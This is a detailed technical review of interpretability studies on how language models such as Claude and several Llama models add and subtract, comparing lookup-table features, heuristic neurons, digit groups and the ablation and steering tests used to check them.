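1. On the approximate path, features for "add something near 57" feed a lookup-table feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the last-digit path, features for "add something ending in 9" feed a lookup-table feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.
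3. Both paths feed features for sums ending in 95, and these promote the answer "95".

The two paths together are enough to determine the answer because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. The nearest to 92 are 95 and 85, at distances of 3 and 7. If the estimate is off by less than 5, the last digit identifies the right answer. The model doesn't need a separate step for the carry, because an estimate based on the whole numbers already includes it.

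When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of that method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

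Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activation for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They sorted the features by hand according to their role in the calculation and the property they respond to.

| Role | Responds to | Operand map |
|---|---|---|
| Add | A number near 57 | Broad band |
| Add | A number ending in 9 | Evenly spaced stripes |
| Lookup table | A number near 36 plus one near 60 | One patch |
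| Lookup table | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | Regular grid of dots |
| Sum | Sums near 92 | Broad diagonal |
| Sum | Sums ending in 5 | Evenly spaced thin diagonals |
| Sum | Sums ending in 95 | Two thin diagonals, at 95 and 195 |

The researchers equate their add features with Nikankin and colleagues' operand heuristics, and their sum features with the result heuristics. The lookup-table features fall between these two types. The feature for 6 and 9 works in either order, so its dots cover 200 of the 10,000 cells. Sums ending in 5 occupy 1,000 cells, and a model would need five such features to cover them (for 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8). It would need 55 for a complete table of last digits.

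### Why a sum takes two steps

The lookup-table features follow from a limit on what one unit can compute. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs before it applies the nonlinear function. If one part of the input depends on $a$ and another on $b$, the total input $N(a,b)$ satisfies

$$N(1,4) + N(2,3) = N(1,3) + N(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four parts. Suppose that a feature detects sums of 5, so that its input is above zero for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then at least one term on the right must also be above zero, and the feature will respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It rules out a feature that computes a general sum directly from the operands. A feature for one pair of digits doesn't run into this problem, and a later feature can collect the outputs of several such pairs.

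Plain neurons like those in GPT-J have the same limit, but Llama's gated neurons can avoid it. If the gate computes $a + b - 4.5$ and the neuron's other vector computes $5.5 - a - b$, their product is positive only when the sum is 5. A Llama neuron could therefore detect a sum in one step from operands that lie along a line. Ameisen and colleagues attribute lookup-table features to the architecture of both the model and the transcoder. A transcoder has no gates, so some of these features may be intermediate steps that only the transcoder needs.

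### Testing the two paths

To test the graph, the researchers changed one group of features at a time in the original model, replacing each activation with its negative, which is a stronger change than ablation. Doing this to the features for an operand's last digit weakened the whole last-digit path but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate features of the operands had the opposite effect.

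Lindsey and colleagues point out that the method forces some effects on nearby features to match the graph, so they give more weight to changes in the model's answer. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made the model confidently answer 98, the number it would get by keeping the tens digit and taking the last digit from 9 + 9. The same test on the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 spread the answers over a range of about 5, as expected if the model still had the sum's approximate size but had lost its last digit.

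To look beyond this one sum, Ameisen and colleagues mapped the weights between 2,931 features that are active on two-digit addition in an 18-layer test model. Most of the connections made sense given the features' operand maps. Some features respond to numbers that start with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and the researchers say that Fourier terms cannot describe them. Another feature promotes "simple" numbers, including small numbers, multiples of 100, and 360.

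### The same feature in other texts

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. One is a list of academic references that includes volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Other features indicate that the journal began around 1960, so the volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup-table feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature was active where an observation began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that the observation would end at minute 45.

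The result of a lookup can also be an intermediate value. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting 9, but other features that respond to the form of the expression help it use the 9 in the multiplication. A label such as "promotes results ending in 5" would therefore describe only one use of a lookup-table feature.

### The same search among Llama's neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for similar categories among the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions. They asked it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For every prompt, they estimated each neuron's contribution to the model's five highest logits, which they call its attribution score. They then tested whether this score could separate, for example, sums ending in 7 from all others, and measured the separation with the AUROC (area under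 the receiver operating characteristic curve):

$$\text{AUROC} = P\left(A(x^+) > A(x^-)\right)$$

Here $x^+$ is a random prompt with the property, $x^-$ is a random prompt without it, and $A$ is the neuron's attribution score. A neuron scores 1 if it always contributes more when the property is present, 0 if it always contributes less, and 0.5 if it is unrelated to the property. Scores of 0 and 1 both mean perfect separation. The researchers listed neurons with scores of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2.

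They found neurons for all ten possible last digits of a sum. The best score for each digit ranged from 0.94 for sums ending in 4 to 0.999 for sums ending in 1. Neuron 21,10677, which had the top score, accounts for 2.4% of the measured output when the sum ends in 1 and 0.04% otherwise. As in Claude, these neurons seem to have uses outside arithmetic. An automatic system that describes neurons from ordinary text linked one of the neurons for sums ending in 7 to years such as 2017.

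#### Tens digits

The search also found neurons for every tens digit. Their maps are noisier, and they may follow the approximate size of the sum rather than its tens digit, but this is hard to check for some digits with these data. For example, of the 1,000 prompts whose sum has a 9 in the tens place, 955 have sums in the 90s and 45 in the 190s. A neuron that responded only to the 90s would still score 0.98 for this tens digit.

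The test is much better for a 4 in the tens place, because 455 sums fall in the 40s and 545 in the 140s. A neuron that singled out just one range would score at most 0.77. The best neuron for this digit scored 0.965, so it must respond to both. At least some neurons therefore follow a pattern that repeats every 100, not just the sum's overall size.

#### Other moduli

For remainders on division by 2 to 9, the search found almost nothing. One neuron promotes odd sums when its activation is positive, and one in the last layer counts against the answer when the sum is not divisible by 5. For 3, 7 and 9, all scores were between 0.4 and 0.6. Arora and colleagues meant this part of the search to check for false positives, since they didn't expect a model that adds in base 10 to need remainders on division by 3.

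Scores for 4, 6 and 8 were somewhat higher, probably because of parity. A perfect detector of even sums scores 0.83 on "divisible by 4", since it rules out the two thirds of non-multiples that are odd but can't distinguish the remaining third from multiples of 4. The same detector scores about 0.80 for 6 and 0.79 for 8. The only neuron that passed for 4 was the parity neuron.

### Why the two searches disagree about moduli

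Nikankin and colleagues' modulo type covers eleven moduli, and Naganna and colleagues gave hundreds of result-modulo labels to addition neurons with the same method. The two searches differ in nearly every respect:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Prompt | Four tokens | Question in a chat |
| Operations | All four | Addition |
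| Operands | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Remainders tested | Operands and result | Result only |
| Quantity scored | Activation, weighted by a logit for result rules | Estimated contribution to the output |
| Positions | Equals sign | All tokens together |
| Neurons | Top 200 in each of 16 layers | Those above 0.5% of the output |
| Pass mark | Matching score of 0.6 | AUROC of 0.8, or 0.2 in reverse |

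The second search would miss many neurons of the modulo type. It would not find the layer-17 neuron that responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, because that rule concerns an operand. It would also miss the neuron for multiples of 13, because that neuron comes from multiplication.

The pass marks explain less. The next table extends the earlier matching-score calculation to the AUROC, again giving the boost needed to pass, in standard deviations of the noise.

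| Rule | Matching score of 0.6 | AUROC of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum is even | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Given remainder on division by 3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Given remainder on division by 5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Given remainder on division by 9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The AUROC test is much stricter than the matching test when the modulus is 2 (parity), about equally strict when it is 3, and more lenient when it is larger. If both tests used the same values, a neuron that passed the matching test for remainders modulo 7 or 9 should easily pass the AUROC test.

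Some neurons with parity labels may be last-digit neurons. The pure wave with period 10 that was labeled "result is odd" has an AUROC of only 0.52 for odd sums, hardly better than chance. Counting the result-modulo labels for each modulus would show how many depend on such cases. If most are for 2 and 5, the two searches have nearly consistent results for addition. If many are for 3, 7 or 9, the results conflict, and the next step would be to run both tests on the same neurons and prompts.

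The AUROC search can also miss relevant neurons. Its results for 2 and 5 include none of the eight neurons with these periods that *Arithmetic in the Wild* found in layer 18 of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The parity neuron for two even operands covers only half of all even sums, so its AUROC for "sum is even" would be 0.75, just too low to pass. The one for an even and an odd operand should have passed easily, so its absence suggests that the 0.5% cutoff or the difference between the two versions of the model also affected the results.

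This search could hardly detect lookup-table neurons. A neuron that responded perfectly to "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", in either order, would cover a fifth of the sums ending in 5 and score only 0.60 for that digit. Arora and colleagues searched for properties of the sum, not combinations of operands, so their results provide little evidence about whether Llama has neurons of this kind.

### Separate groups for units, tens and hundreds

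*Modular Arithmetic* starts from digit positions instead of a list of rules. It tests four models on sums and differences of three-digit numbers, after one worked example. It uses only numbers that need no carrying or borrowing, so that each digit of the result depends only on the two digits in the same position. For 347 + 231, the units task is 7 + 1, the tens task is 4 + 3, and the hundreds task is 3 + 2.

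For every neuron and digit position, they grouped the prompts by digit pair and computed a Fisher score:

$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

Here $c$ is a digit pair, such as 7 and 1 in the units place, and $n_c$ is the number of prompts that contain it. The neuron's activation on those prompts has mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, and $\mu$ is its mean over all prompts. The score is high if the activation varies a lot between digit pairs and little within each pair. With 1,000 prompts and 55 possible pairs, a neuron whose activation did not depend on the digit pair would score about 0.06.

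The researchers tried several cutoffs and kept the ones that worked best in later tests. For addition in Llama 3 8B, these were 0.6 for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds. A score of 0.5 means the digit pair accounts for a third of the variation in a neuron's activation, so some of these neurons mostly respond to other things. Together, the groups contain 60.3% of the neurons in the relevant layers, while Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5%. Many of the neurons in the groups probably respond to digits without having much effect on the answer.

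#### Swapping one digit

To test the groups, the researchers replaced one group's activations with those from another prompt. For example, replacing the units group's activations in 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773 should change the answer to 573. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to exactly the intended number when the two prompts shared their first operand.

| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
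|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

With hundreds of possible answers, chance would give far lower rates than these. When the researchers swapped the hundreds group in Llama 3 8B, the average probability of the intended sum rose from 0.23% to 45.79%. Each group mainly affects its own digit, which is good evidence that the model handles the digits at least partly separately.

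The separation is less clean than the paper suggests. Swapping the units group in the same model lowered the probability of the original sum by 79 percentage points, but the intended sum gained only 31. Another 11 points went to the number with both the tens and units digits of the other prompt's sum. About 30 points went to answers that are not any combination of the two sums' digits, so the swap often disrupted the calculation instead of changing one digit.

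Gemma 2 9B, the fourth model, writes its answers one digit at a time. While it was producing the hundreds digit, it had a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a group for the tens digit that shrank after a few layers, and no group for the units digit. It apparently works on the digit it will write next and perhaps checks the following one for a carry.

#### What happens to the carry

The researchers also swapped in units digits that should produce a carry. In 347 + 231 = 578, taking the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 changes the last digit to 2. If the group also contained the carry, the tens digit would go up by one and the answer would be 582. In Llama 3 8B, answers without the carry, such as 572, gained much more probability than answers with it. The researchers conclude that other parts of the model probably handle the carry.

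This result doesn't fit well with the simplest version of Anthropic's two-path account, if that account is applied to Llama. An estimate near 578 combined with a last digit of 2 should favour 582, which is 4 away, over 572, which is 6 away. Across all the digits possible in this test, the number with the carry is nearer exactly as often as the number without it, so the two should gain about equally. The preference for keeping the tens digit fits better with separate digit groups. But Claude may work differently, and a size estimate that runs slightly low, like the 92 for 36 + 59, would also favour the smaller number.

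### Heuristic neurons as pieces of digit routines

The proposal that individual heuristic neurons approximate steps in these digit routines rests on a small qualitative analysis, which *Modular Arithmetic* calls preliminary. The analysis covered the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores for each digit position in each of ten layers, and plotted each neuron's average activation against the two operands' digits in each place. The hundreds group included a neuron for results from 900 to 999, while the units group included one for results ending in 6 and the layer-19 neuron for even results.

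The match between heuristic and group also results partly from how the researchers selected and plotted the neurons. They chose neurons for their sensitivity to one digit position, then plotted them against the digits in that position. On such a plot, a neuron that responds to results from 880 to 980 would look much like one that responds to results starting with 9. The Fisher score does not distinguish digit-specific neurons from wave-like ones either, because a pure wave with period 100 would score far above 1 for the tens digits.

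The AUROC scores published by Arora and colleagues give a rough way to tell neurons that respond to a single final digit from neurons whose response follows a wave across the digits. A neuron that responds only to sums ending in 7 scores 1 for that digit and 0.44 for 6 and 8. A pure wave that peaks at 7 scores 0.83 for 6 and 8, and one that peaks halfway between 6 and 7 scores 0.94 for both 6 and 7.

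The list contains three last-digit neurons from layers 19 and 20, and each meets the threshold for two neighbouring digits. For example, neuron 20,3964 scores 0.91 for sums ending in 6 and 0.92 for sums ending in 7. From layer 21 onwards, no neuron scores above 0.8 for two last digits with the same sign of activation. Three neurons is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that responses are wave-like in the earlier layers and become sharper and digit-like closer to the output.

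Some of the tens-digit neurons also look like waves. Neuron 20,11837 scores 0.93 for both 3 and 4 in the tens place, so its response seems to continue across the boundary at 40. Neuron 19,5338 passes the search's test for both 2 and 7 in the tens place, as a wave with period 50 would. The search lists it once under each digit, although a single wave would explain both entries.

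## What happens when neurons of one type are switched off or altered

An operand map shows when a neuron is active, but not whether the model needs it for the prompts that fit its label. If a neuron labelled "result ends in 7" helps to produce answers ending in 7, switching it off should reduce accuracy on those sums more than on others. Nikankin and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. Du and colleagues went further and tried to change the right answer into a particular wrong one.

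### Switching off every neuron with one label

In the first experiment, Nikankin and colleagues tested one rule at a time, such as "first operand is even". They drew 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that do not, all of which Llama-3-8B normally answers correctly. They then set every neuron labeled with that rule to zero and ran all 200 prompts again. They did this for dozens of rules in each operation, but never switched off a whole family of neurons, such as all range neurons, at once.

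| Operation | Accuracy afterwards, fitting prompts | Accuracy afterwards, other prompts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% | 30 |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% | 24 |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% | 9 |
| Division | 78% | 91% | 13 |

The reported average drop on prompts that fit the rule is 29 percentage points, from a starting accuracy of 95%. The 95% seems to be the model's accuracy on arithmetic in general, since it normally gets all the test prompts right. Counted from 100%, the averages in the table imply a loss of about 30 points on prompts that fit the rule and 12 on the others. The damage is therefore selective, but the loss on prompts that do not fit the rule is still more than a third as large.

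Some of this general damage may come from setting activations to zero, and replacing them with their averages might give different results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found that ablation-based scores are very sensitive to seemingly minor choices like this.

Switching off neurons of one type hurts performance more on prompts that fit the type's rule than on other prompts, but this gap is smallest for multiplication. There, some neurons labeled with broad rules such as "result is even" respond only slightly more strongly, if at all, to prompts that fit the rule. Switching off a group with many such neurons would hurt performance on both kinds of prompts about equally.

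### Why most answers survive

Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy does not collapse. The first is that some neurons are inactive on prompts that fit their rule, which the 0.6 threshold allows, so switching them off may have little effect on those prompts.

The second reason is that several unrelated rules support each answer. The prompt "226 - 68 =" fits more than 80 rules on the list: 33 about remainders, 21 about digits and roughly 30 about ranges. Not all of these rules have neurons, but removing the neurons for one rule leaves many others that support 158.

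Partial damage also doesn't show up in accuracy, which changes only when another token overtakes the correct one. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the correct answer, 158, leads its nearest rival by 4 logits, and that the neurons for each of three rules contribute 1.5 to this lead. Removing one or two of these groups shrinks the lead but keeps 158 in first place, while removing all three changes the answer.

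### Switching off the neurons that fit one prompt

The second experiment switched off neurons for many rules at once. For each prompt, the researchers listed the rules that fit its operands and correct answer. They then set to zero the neurons with the highest matching scores for those rules, up to about 80 per layer. For comparison, they switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random from those whose rules do not fit the prompt.

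Removing neurons reduced accuracy much more when their rules fitted the prompt than when they didn't. This was true of all four operations in Llama-3-8B, and also of Llama-3-70B, where the researchers removed up to about 160 neurons per layer. The effect was weaker in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

This experiment is more convincing than the first because the researchers could identify the important neurons for a prompt from its numbers and a list of labels. It also supports their view that many small contributions add up to a correct answer. But the two groups of neurons differ in more than whether their rules fit. The first group has the best matching scores, while the second is a random selection, so the first may have clearer or stronger responses.

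The labels also come from complete operand maps, which include the test prompts. A cleaner test would label the neurons using half of the operand pairs and measure the effect of switching them off on the other half. The result would probably hold, because most patterns are regular enough.

### Why the model sometimes gets the answer wrong

Nikankin and colleagues also asked whether the heuristics could explain the model's mistakes. They compared 50 prompts that the model answers correctly with 50 that it gets wrong, and considered two explanations. The model might fail on a prompt because too few neurons match it, or because enough neurons match but give the correct answer too little support.

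The first explanation failed because the wrong answers had more matching neurons on average than the right ones. To test the second, the researchers multiplied each neuron's activation by the logit that its value vector gives to the correct answer, and added the results. The total was slightly higher for prompts the model gets right. They conclude that the model fails mainly because its heuristic neurons promote the correct answer too weakly.

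This is modest evidence, since the difference is slight and the samples are small. The total also omits support for other tokens, which matters as much as support for the right number because a model gives a wrong answer when another token has a higher logit. If more of the wrong answers came from multiplication or division, the broad labels in those operations could explain why the wrong answers had more matching neurons.

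The result on the number of matching neurons matters more for the sorting into types. If a label were a good guide to what a neuron does on each prompt that fits it, more matching neurons should mean more support for the answer. The amount of support evidently depends on things the labels leave out, such as how strongly each neuron responds to the particular prompt.

### Turning 136 into 137

Damaging an answer is easier than replacing it with a chosen one. Du and colleagues attempted the second with their 320 addition neurons in Llama-3-8B. They first trained a classifier for each digit place, which predicts the digit of the sum from the neurons' activations:

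$$\hat{y} = a\,W_1 W_2$$

Here $a$ is the list of 320 activations, and $\hat{y}$ contains a score for each of the ten digits. The two matrices have no nonlinear function between them, so their product is a table with one weight for each pair of neuron and digit. The researchers trained the classifiers on 8,000 sums and tested them on 2,000 others, and each of the three was more than 90% accurate on the test sums. For each digit, they ranked the neurons by the absolute value of their weights.

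To make the model answer "120 + 16 =" with 137, they changed two groups of neurons:

1. They set the 50 top-ranked neurons for sums ending in 6 to zero.
2. They set the 50 top-ranked neurons for sums ending in 7 to their average activation on such sums.

The table gives the average success rate over all pairs of original and target digits.

| Model and task | Top neurons used per digit | Success rate |
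|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, addition, last digit | 50 | 81.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, addition, tens digit | 50 | 68.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, addition, hundreds digit | 100 | 39.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, subtraction, last digit | 150 | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, addition, last digit | 50 | 49.4% |
| Llama-3-70B, addition, last digit | 50 or 640 (the paper gives both) | 42.3% |

These rates are far above what random errors would produce. The intervention is large, though, since two groups of 50 can make up nearly a third of the 320 neurons. Success seems to mean only that the chosen digit changed as intended, so the rates do not show how often the other digits stayed the same. Changing the hundreds digit almost never worked for sums below 200.

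#### Side effects and failures

When the researchers did only the first step, accuracy dropped sharply on sums with the digit in question and mildly on other sums. They attribute the milder drop to superposition, in which one neuron takes part in several unrelated functions.

They also print five failures for each of two digit pairs. In all ten, the model gave either the correct answer or no answer. When they tried to change a final 0 to a 2, it gave no answer for three of the five sums, including 95 + 195, and the correct answer for the other two. When they tried to change a 0 to a 4, it gave the correct answer for four sums and no answer for one.

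The same method can correct mistakes. Of 388 sums for which the model got the last digit wrong, the researchers corrected 213 by steering the model towards the right digit. They had to know the right digit in advance, so the method can test the neurons but can't make the model more accurate in practice.

#### Success depends on the distance between digits

Du and colleagues noticed that the method often fails for last digits that are 4 or 5 apart, and they suspect a connection with the helix. Their full results allow a closer look. Arrange the ten digits in a circle, so that 9 is next to 0, and average the success rates by the number of steps between the original digit and the target:

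| Steps around the circle | Last digit | Tens digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 71% |
| 2 | 93% | 82% |
| 3 | 78% | 54% |
| 4 | 68% | 72% |
| 5 | 62% | 54% |

The success rate falls steadily as the distance between the two digits around the circle increases. Changing a 9 to a 0 worked 99.4% of the time, because the two digits are neighbors on the circle even though they are as far apart as two digits can be on a number line. If every last digit had its own independent set of neurons, the distance should make little difference.

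Neurons with wave-like responses would produce this pattern, because neighbouring digits have similar activations and switching between them takes only a small change. But neurons for the approximate size of the sum could also produce it. If those neurons still indicate a number near 139, they make 140 more likely than the other numbers ending in 0, and the nearest number with the target last digit is never more than 5 away.

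The tens digit is harder to explain by the size of the change, because success does not fall steadily as the change grows. For each of the ten target digits, changes by an even number of steps work better on average than changes by an odd number. A wave with period 20 would produce this pattern, because it has the same value after a shift of 20 or 40 but the opposite value after 10, 30 or 50. If the intervention left some period-20 neurons unchanged, they would interfere only with the odd changes.

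*Arithmetic in the Wild* found neurons with this period in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, and Nikankin and colleagues' list has no type for them. The alternation is indirect evidence, since any neurons that separate even from odd tens digits would produce it. Still, it suggests that the neurons resisting the change work together in a way the types do not capture.

#### Most of these neurons did not have the matching label

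Few of the neurons in the experiment can have had the relevant type, so it does not really test neurons sorted into types. Only 66 of the 320 passed the matching test for any digit in any place. A neuron can have at most one last-digit label, because the ten rules cover separate prompts and no two can each account for 60% of the same top list. On average, then, fewer than seven neurons were labelled for each last digit, while the intervention used 50.

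Du and colleagues also ranked the neurons by signal-to-noise ratio, which is the difference between a neuron's average activation on sums with a given digit and its average on other sums, relative to the spread of both. Neurons chosen this way worked much better than random ones but clearly worse than those chosen with the classifier. Like the matching score, the signal-to-noise ratio is calculated for each neuron separately, whereas the classifier uses all 320 together. Control over a digit apparently depends on combinations of neurons, including many whose individual activations do not distinguish that digit from others.

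### What the labels already guarantee

The first ablation experiment has a circularity problem. A neuron is labelled "result ends in 7" because it is especially active, or contributes especially strongly, on sums ending in 7, so it is unsurprising that switching it off does more harm on those sums. One reader raises this objection in online notes on Nikankin and colleagues' paper, and finds the experiment by prompt more convincing.

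For rules about the result, the overlap is almost exact. Write $\ell_n(r)$ for the logit that neuron $n$'s value vector gives to the correct answer $r$. Leaving aside later layers and the final rescaling of the stream, switching off a group $G$ on prompt $x$ lowers the correct answer's logit by

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_{n \in G} h_n(x)\,\ell_n(r)$$

Each term is the product that the labelling procedure uses to rank prompts. The procedure selects neurons for which this product is high on prompts that fit the rule, and the ablation then removes it. The test is less circular for rules about operands, because their labels depend only on the activation. Even then, ablating a neuron removes almost nothing on prompts where its activation is close to zero.

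The same circularity weakens the comparison in the second experiment. Neurons whose rules do not fit a prompt will tend to be less active on it, so removing them should do less harm even if heuristic types are not the best way to group neurons.

A constructed example shows how a neuron can pass this test with the wrong label. One neuron's contribution is a sine wave in the sum, with period 10 and a peak at sums ending in 7. Another neuron contributes 1 on sums ending in 7 and 0 on all others. The table shows how much more each neuron contributes, on average, when the sum's last digit is in a given set than when it isn't.

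| Last digits in the set | Advantage for the wave | Advantage for the pure 7-detector |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 to 9 | 1.29 | 0.20 |

Both neurons get the label "result ends in 7", and switching off either one hurts performance on those sums more than on others. The published experiment makes only the comparison in the first row, where the two neurons barely differ. They differ clearly in the other rows, where the advantage shrinks for the detector as the set grows but increases for the wave. A researcher could apply this check to real neurons by measuring the loss separately for each last digit.

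### The missing comparison

The experiments compare fitting prompts with other prompts, and fitting neurons with non-fitting or random ones. Naganna and colleagues likewise use random groups of the same size as their control. What is missing is a comparison with groups that someone has formed on a different principle, such as these:

- neurons with the same period and similar peaks, regardless of their labels
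- neurons that respond to an arbitrary set of results, such as 137 to 167, or sums ending in 6 or 7
- neurons that are equally active on the test prompts but have unrelated labels

Each comparison group should have as many neurons as the original group, in the same layers and with similar patching effects. The groups should also be equally active on the test prompts, because zeroing a more active group removes more from the residual stream. This matching tests whether the type predicts anything beyond its neurons being active. If types are the right unit, the damage should follow the boundaries of their rules more closely than those of the comparison groups.

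Suppose a researcher switches off the neurons labelled "result between 150 and 180". If the model uses that interval, the loss should be clearly greater at 179 than at 182. If the neurons instead have gradual responses that are high in this region, the two losses should be almost equal, and an interval from 145 to 175 might fit just as well. An average over 100 prompts that fit the label and 100 that don't cannot distinguish these cases, because most of the prompts that don't fit have results far from the boundary.

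The digit groups in *Modular Arithmetic* and the period clusters in *Arithmetic in the Wild* are rival groupings that have passed separate tests. These results cannot show which grouping is best, because the groups differ greatly in size and neither study tested heuristic-type groups under the same conditions.

Several explanations often pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. It found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several incompatible algorithms that scored perfectly on an intervention test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that anyone who claims to have found a network's true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

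### How defenders can reply

Defenders of the types can reply that a neuron may be active without affecting the model's answer. It might respond strongly to even operands while its value vector has no influence on the answer, or while other neurons cancel its contribution. Switching it off would then harm prompts with even operands no more than other prompts, so the experiment could have failed.

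Research on image recognition supports this reply. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off single units in networks that classify photographs. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered one network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing units that responded more selectively to one class generally did more damage to accuracy on some single class. However, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes in a review of earlier work that the damaged class was not always the one the unit preferred.

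The reply is weaker for arithmetic neurons, because Nikankin and colleagues had already used patching to select neurons that affect the answer. Labels for result rules also depend on the value vector, so the reply works best for operand rules, where the label contains no information about the neuron's effect. Separate averages for operand and result rules would show how much of the 29-point drop comes from operand rules, where the test is less circular.

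Defenders can also point out that a label is much simpler than the map it summarises. A rule such as "first operand is even" reduces an addition map's 90,601 cells to a few words. Such short descriptions are good enough to pick out the neurons that matter for a given prompt, which is a real finding even if another set of descriptions might pick them out better.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they based the types on patterns that people can recognise, and they suggest looking for a method without this human bias. Their main claim is that the model combines many small contributions from neurons that respond to different patterns. This claim does not depend on the exact list of types, so it would still hold if groups based on period did better in the missing comparison. Their description of the heuristics as unrelated would then be harder to defend, because waves with different periods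 are parts of a single code for the same number.

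## Whether a neuron keeps its type when conditions change

Nikankin and colleagues labelled most of their neurons on one kind of prompt in fully trained models. If a type describes the neuron itself, the neuron should keep it when the same sum is worded differently. One might also expect the type to settle at some point during training. Stable importance is not evidence of a stable type, because a neuron can stay important for arithmetic while changing what it responds to.

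### The same sums as symbols, code and word problems

Naganna and colleagues tested three models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B) on the same calculations in three formats: bare symbols such as "226 - 68 =", Python code, and word problems. Accuracy varied widely by format. Of 2,520 multiplications with answers below 1,000, the 1B model solved 21% as symbols, 48% as word problems and 73% as code. The 8B model solved 75% as symbols, 65% as word problems and 97% as code.

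The answer nevertheless appears at the same depth in every format. In the 8B model, linear probes can read it with more than 50% accuracy from layer 19 onwards, whether the sum is written in symbols, code or words. The starting layer is also the same for every format in each of the two smaller models, at layer 18 in one and layer 14 in the other.

The researchers selected the important neurons for each format separately, using only prompts that the model answers correctly, and kept the neurons that were on all three lists. In the 8B model this left between 733 and 803 shared neurons, depending on the operation. They then ran two tests on shared sets of different sizes:

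- In the keep-only test, they replaced every other neuron in the late MLPs with its average activation. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the whole model with roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. It rose more slowly for multiplication and division.
- In the knockout test, they replaced only the shared neurons. Faithfulness fell quickly, while replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

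Both tests leave attention and the earlier layers intact, so they show only that the shared neurons can carry out the last stage of the calculation. Comparing the shared neurons with neurons that matter in only one format would be a stricter test than comparing them with random neurons.

### Repairing a wrong answer with activations from another format

The researchers also looked at problems that a model solves as code or as a word problem but not in symbols. They recorded the shared neurons' activations while the model solved each problem and copied them into the failed run with symbols. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying those of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

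Division was less regular. Transfers from word problems corrected about 90% of the failures, but transfers from code became less successful as the researchers included more neurons. They suspect that the larger sets contain neurons with activation patterns specific to code.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model fails because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses different neurons for each format. The transfers support this, but they don't show where the failure begins. These neurons write the answer, which the donor run had already computed, so copying their activations largely copies the answer. The repair would still work if, for example, attention had delivered the wrong operands in the failed run.

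It also provides little evidence about whether neurons keep their types. A neuron could respond to different properties of the numbers in code and in symbols, and its activation from the successful run could still push the model towards the right answer.

### Two measures of agreement between labels

To compare types, Naganna and colleagues labelled each shared neuron separately in every format, using the usual matching rule and threshold. They then grouped the labels into families such as "result range" or "operand modulo". Suppose that one neuron has these families:

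| Format | Families |
|---|---|
| Symbols | Result range, result pattern |
| Code | Result range, result pattern |
| Word problem | Result range, result pattern, result modulo |

The exact match rate counts a neuron only if its families are the same in all three formats, so this neuron fails. Jaccard similarity, another name for intersection over union, gives partial credit. Symbols and code score 1, and each of them scores 2/3 with the word problem, for a pairwise average of 0.78. A three-way version divides the families present in every format by those present in any, which gives 2/3. The results for Llama-3-8B are:

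| Measure | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 53.9% | 23.5% | 20.1% | 24.8% | 30.6% |
| Pairwise Jaccard | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
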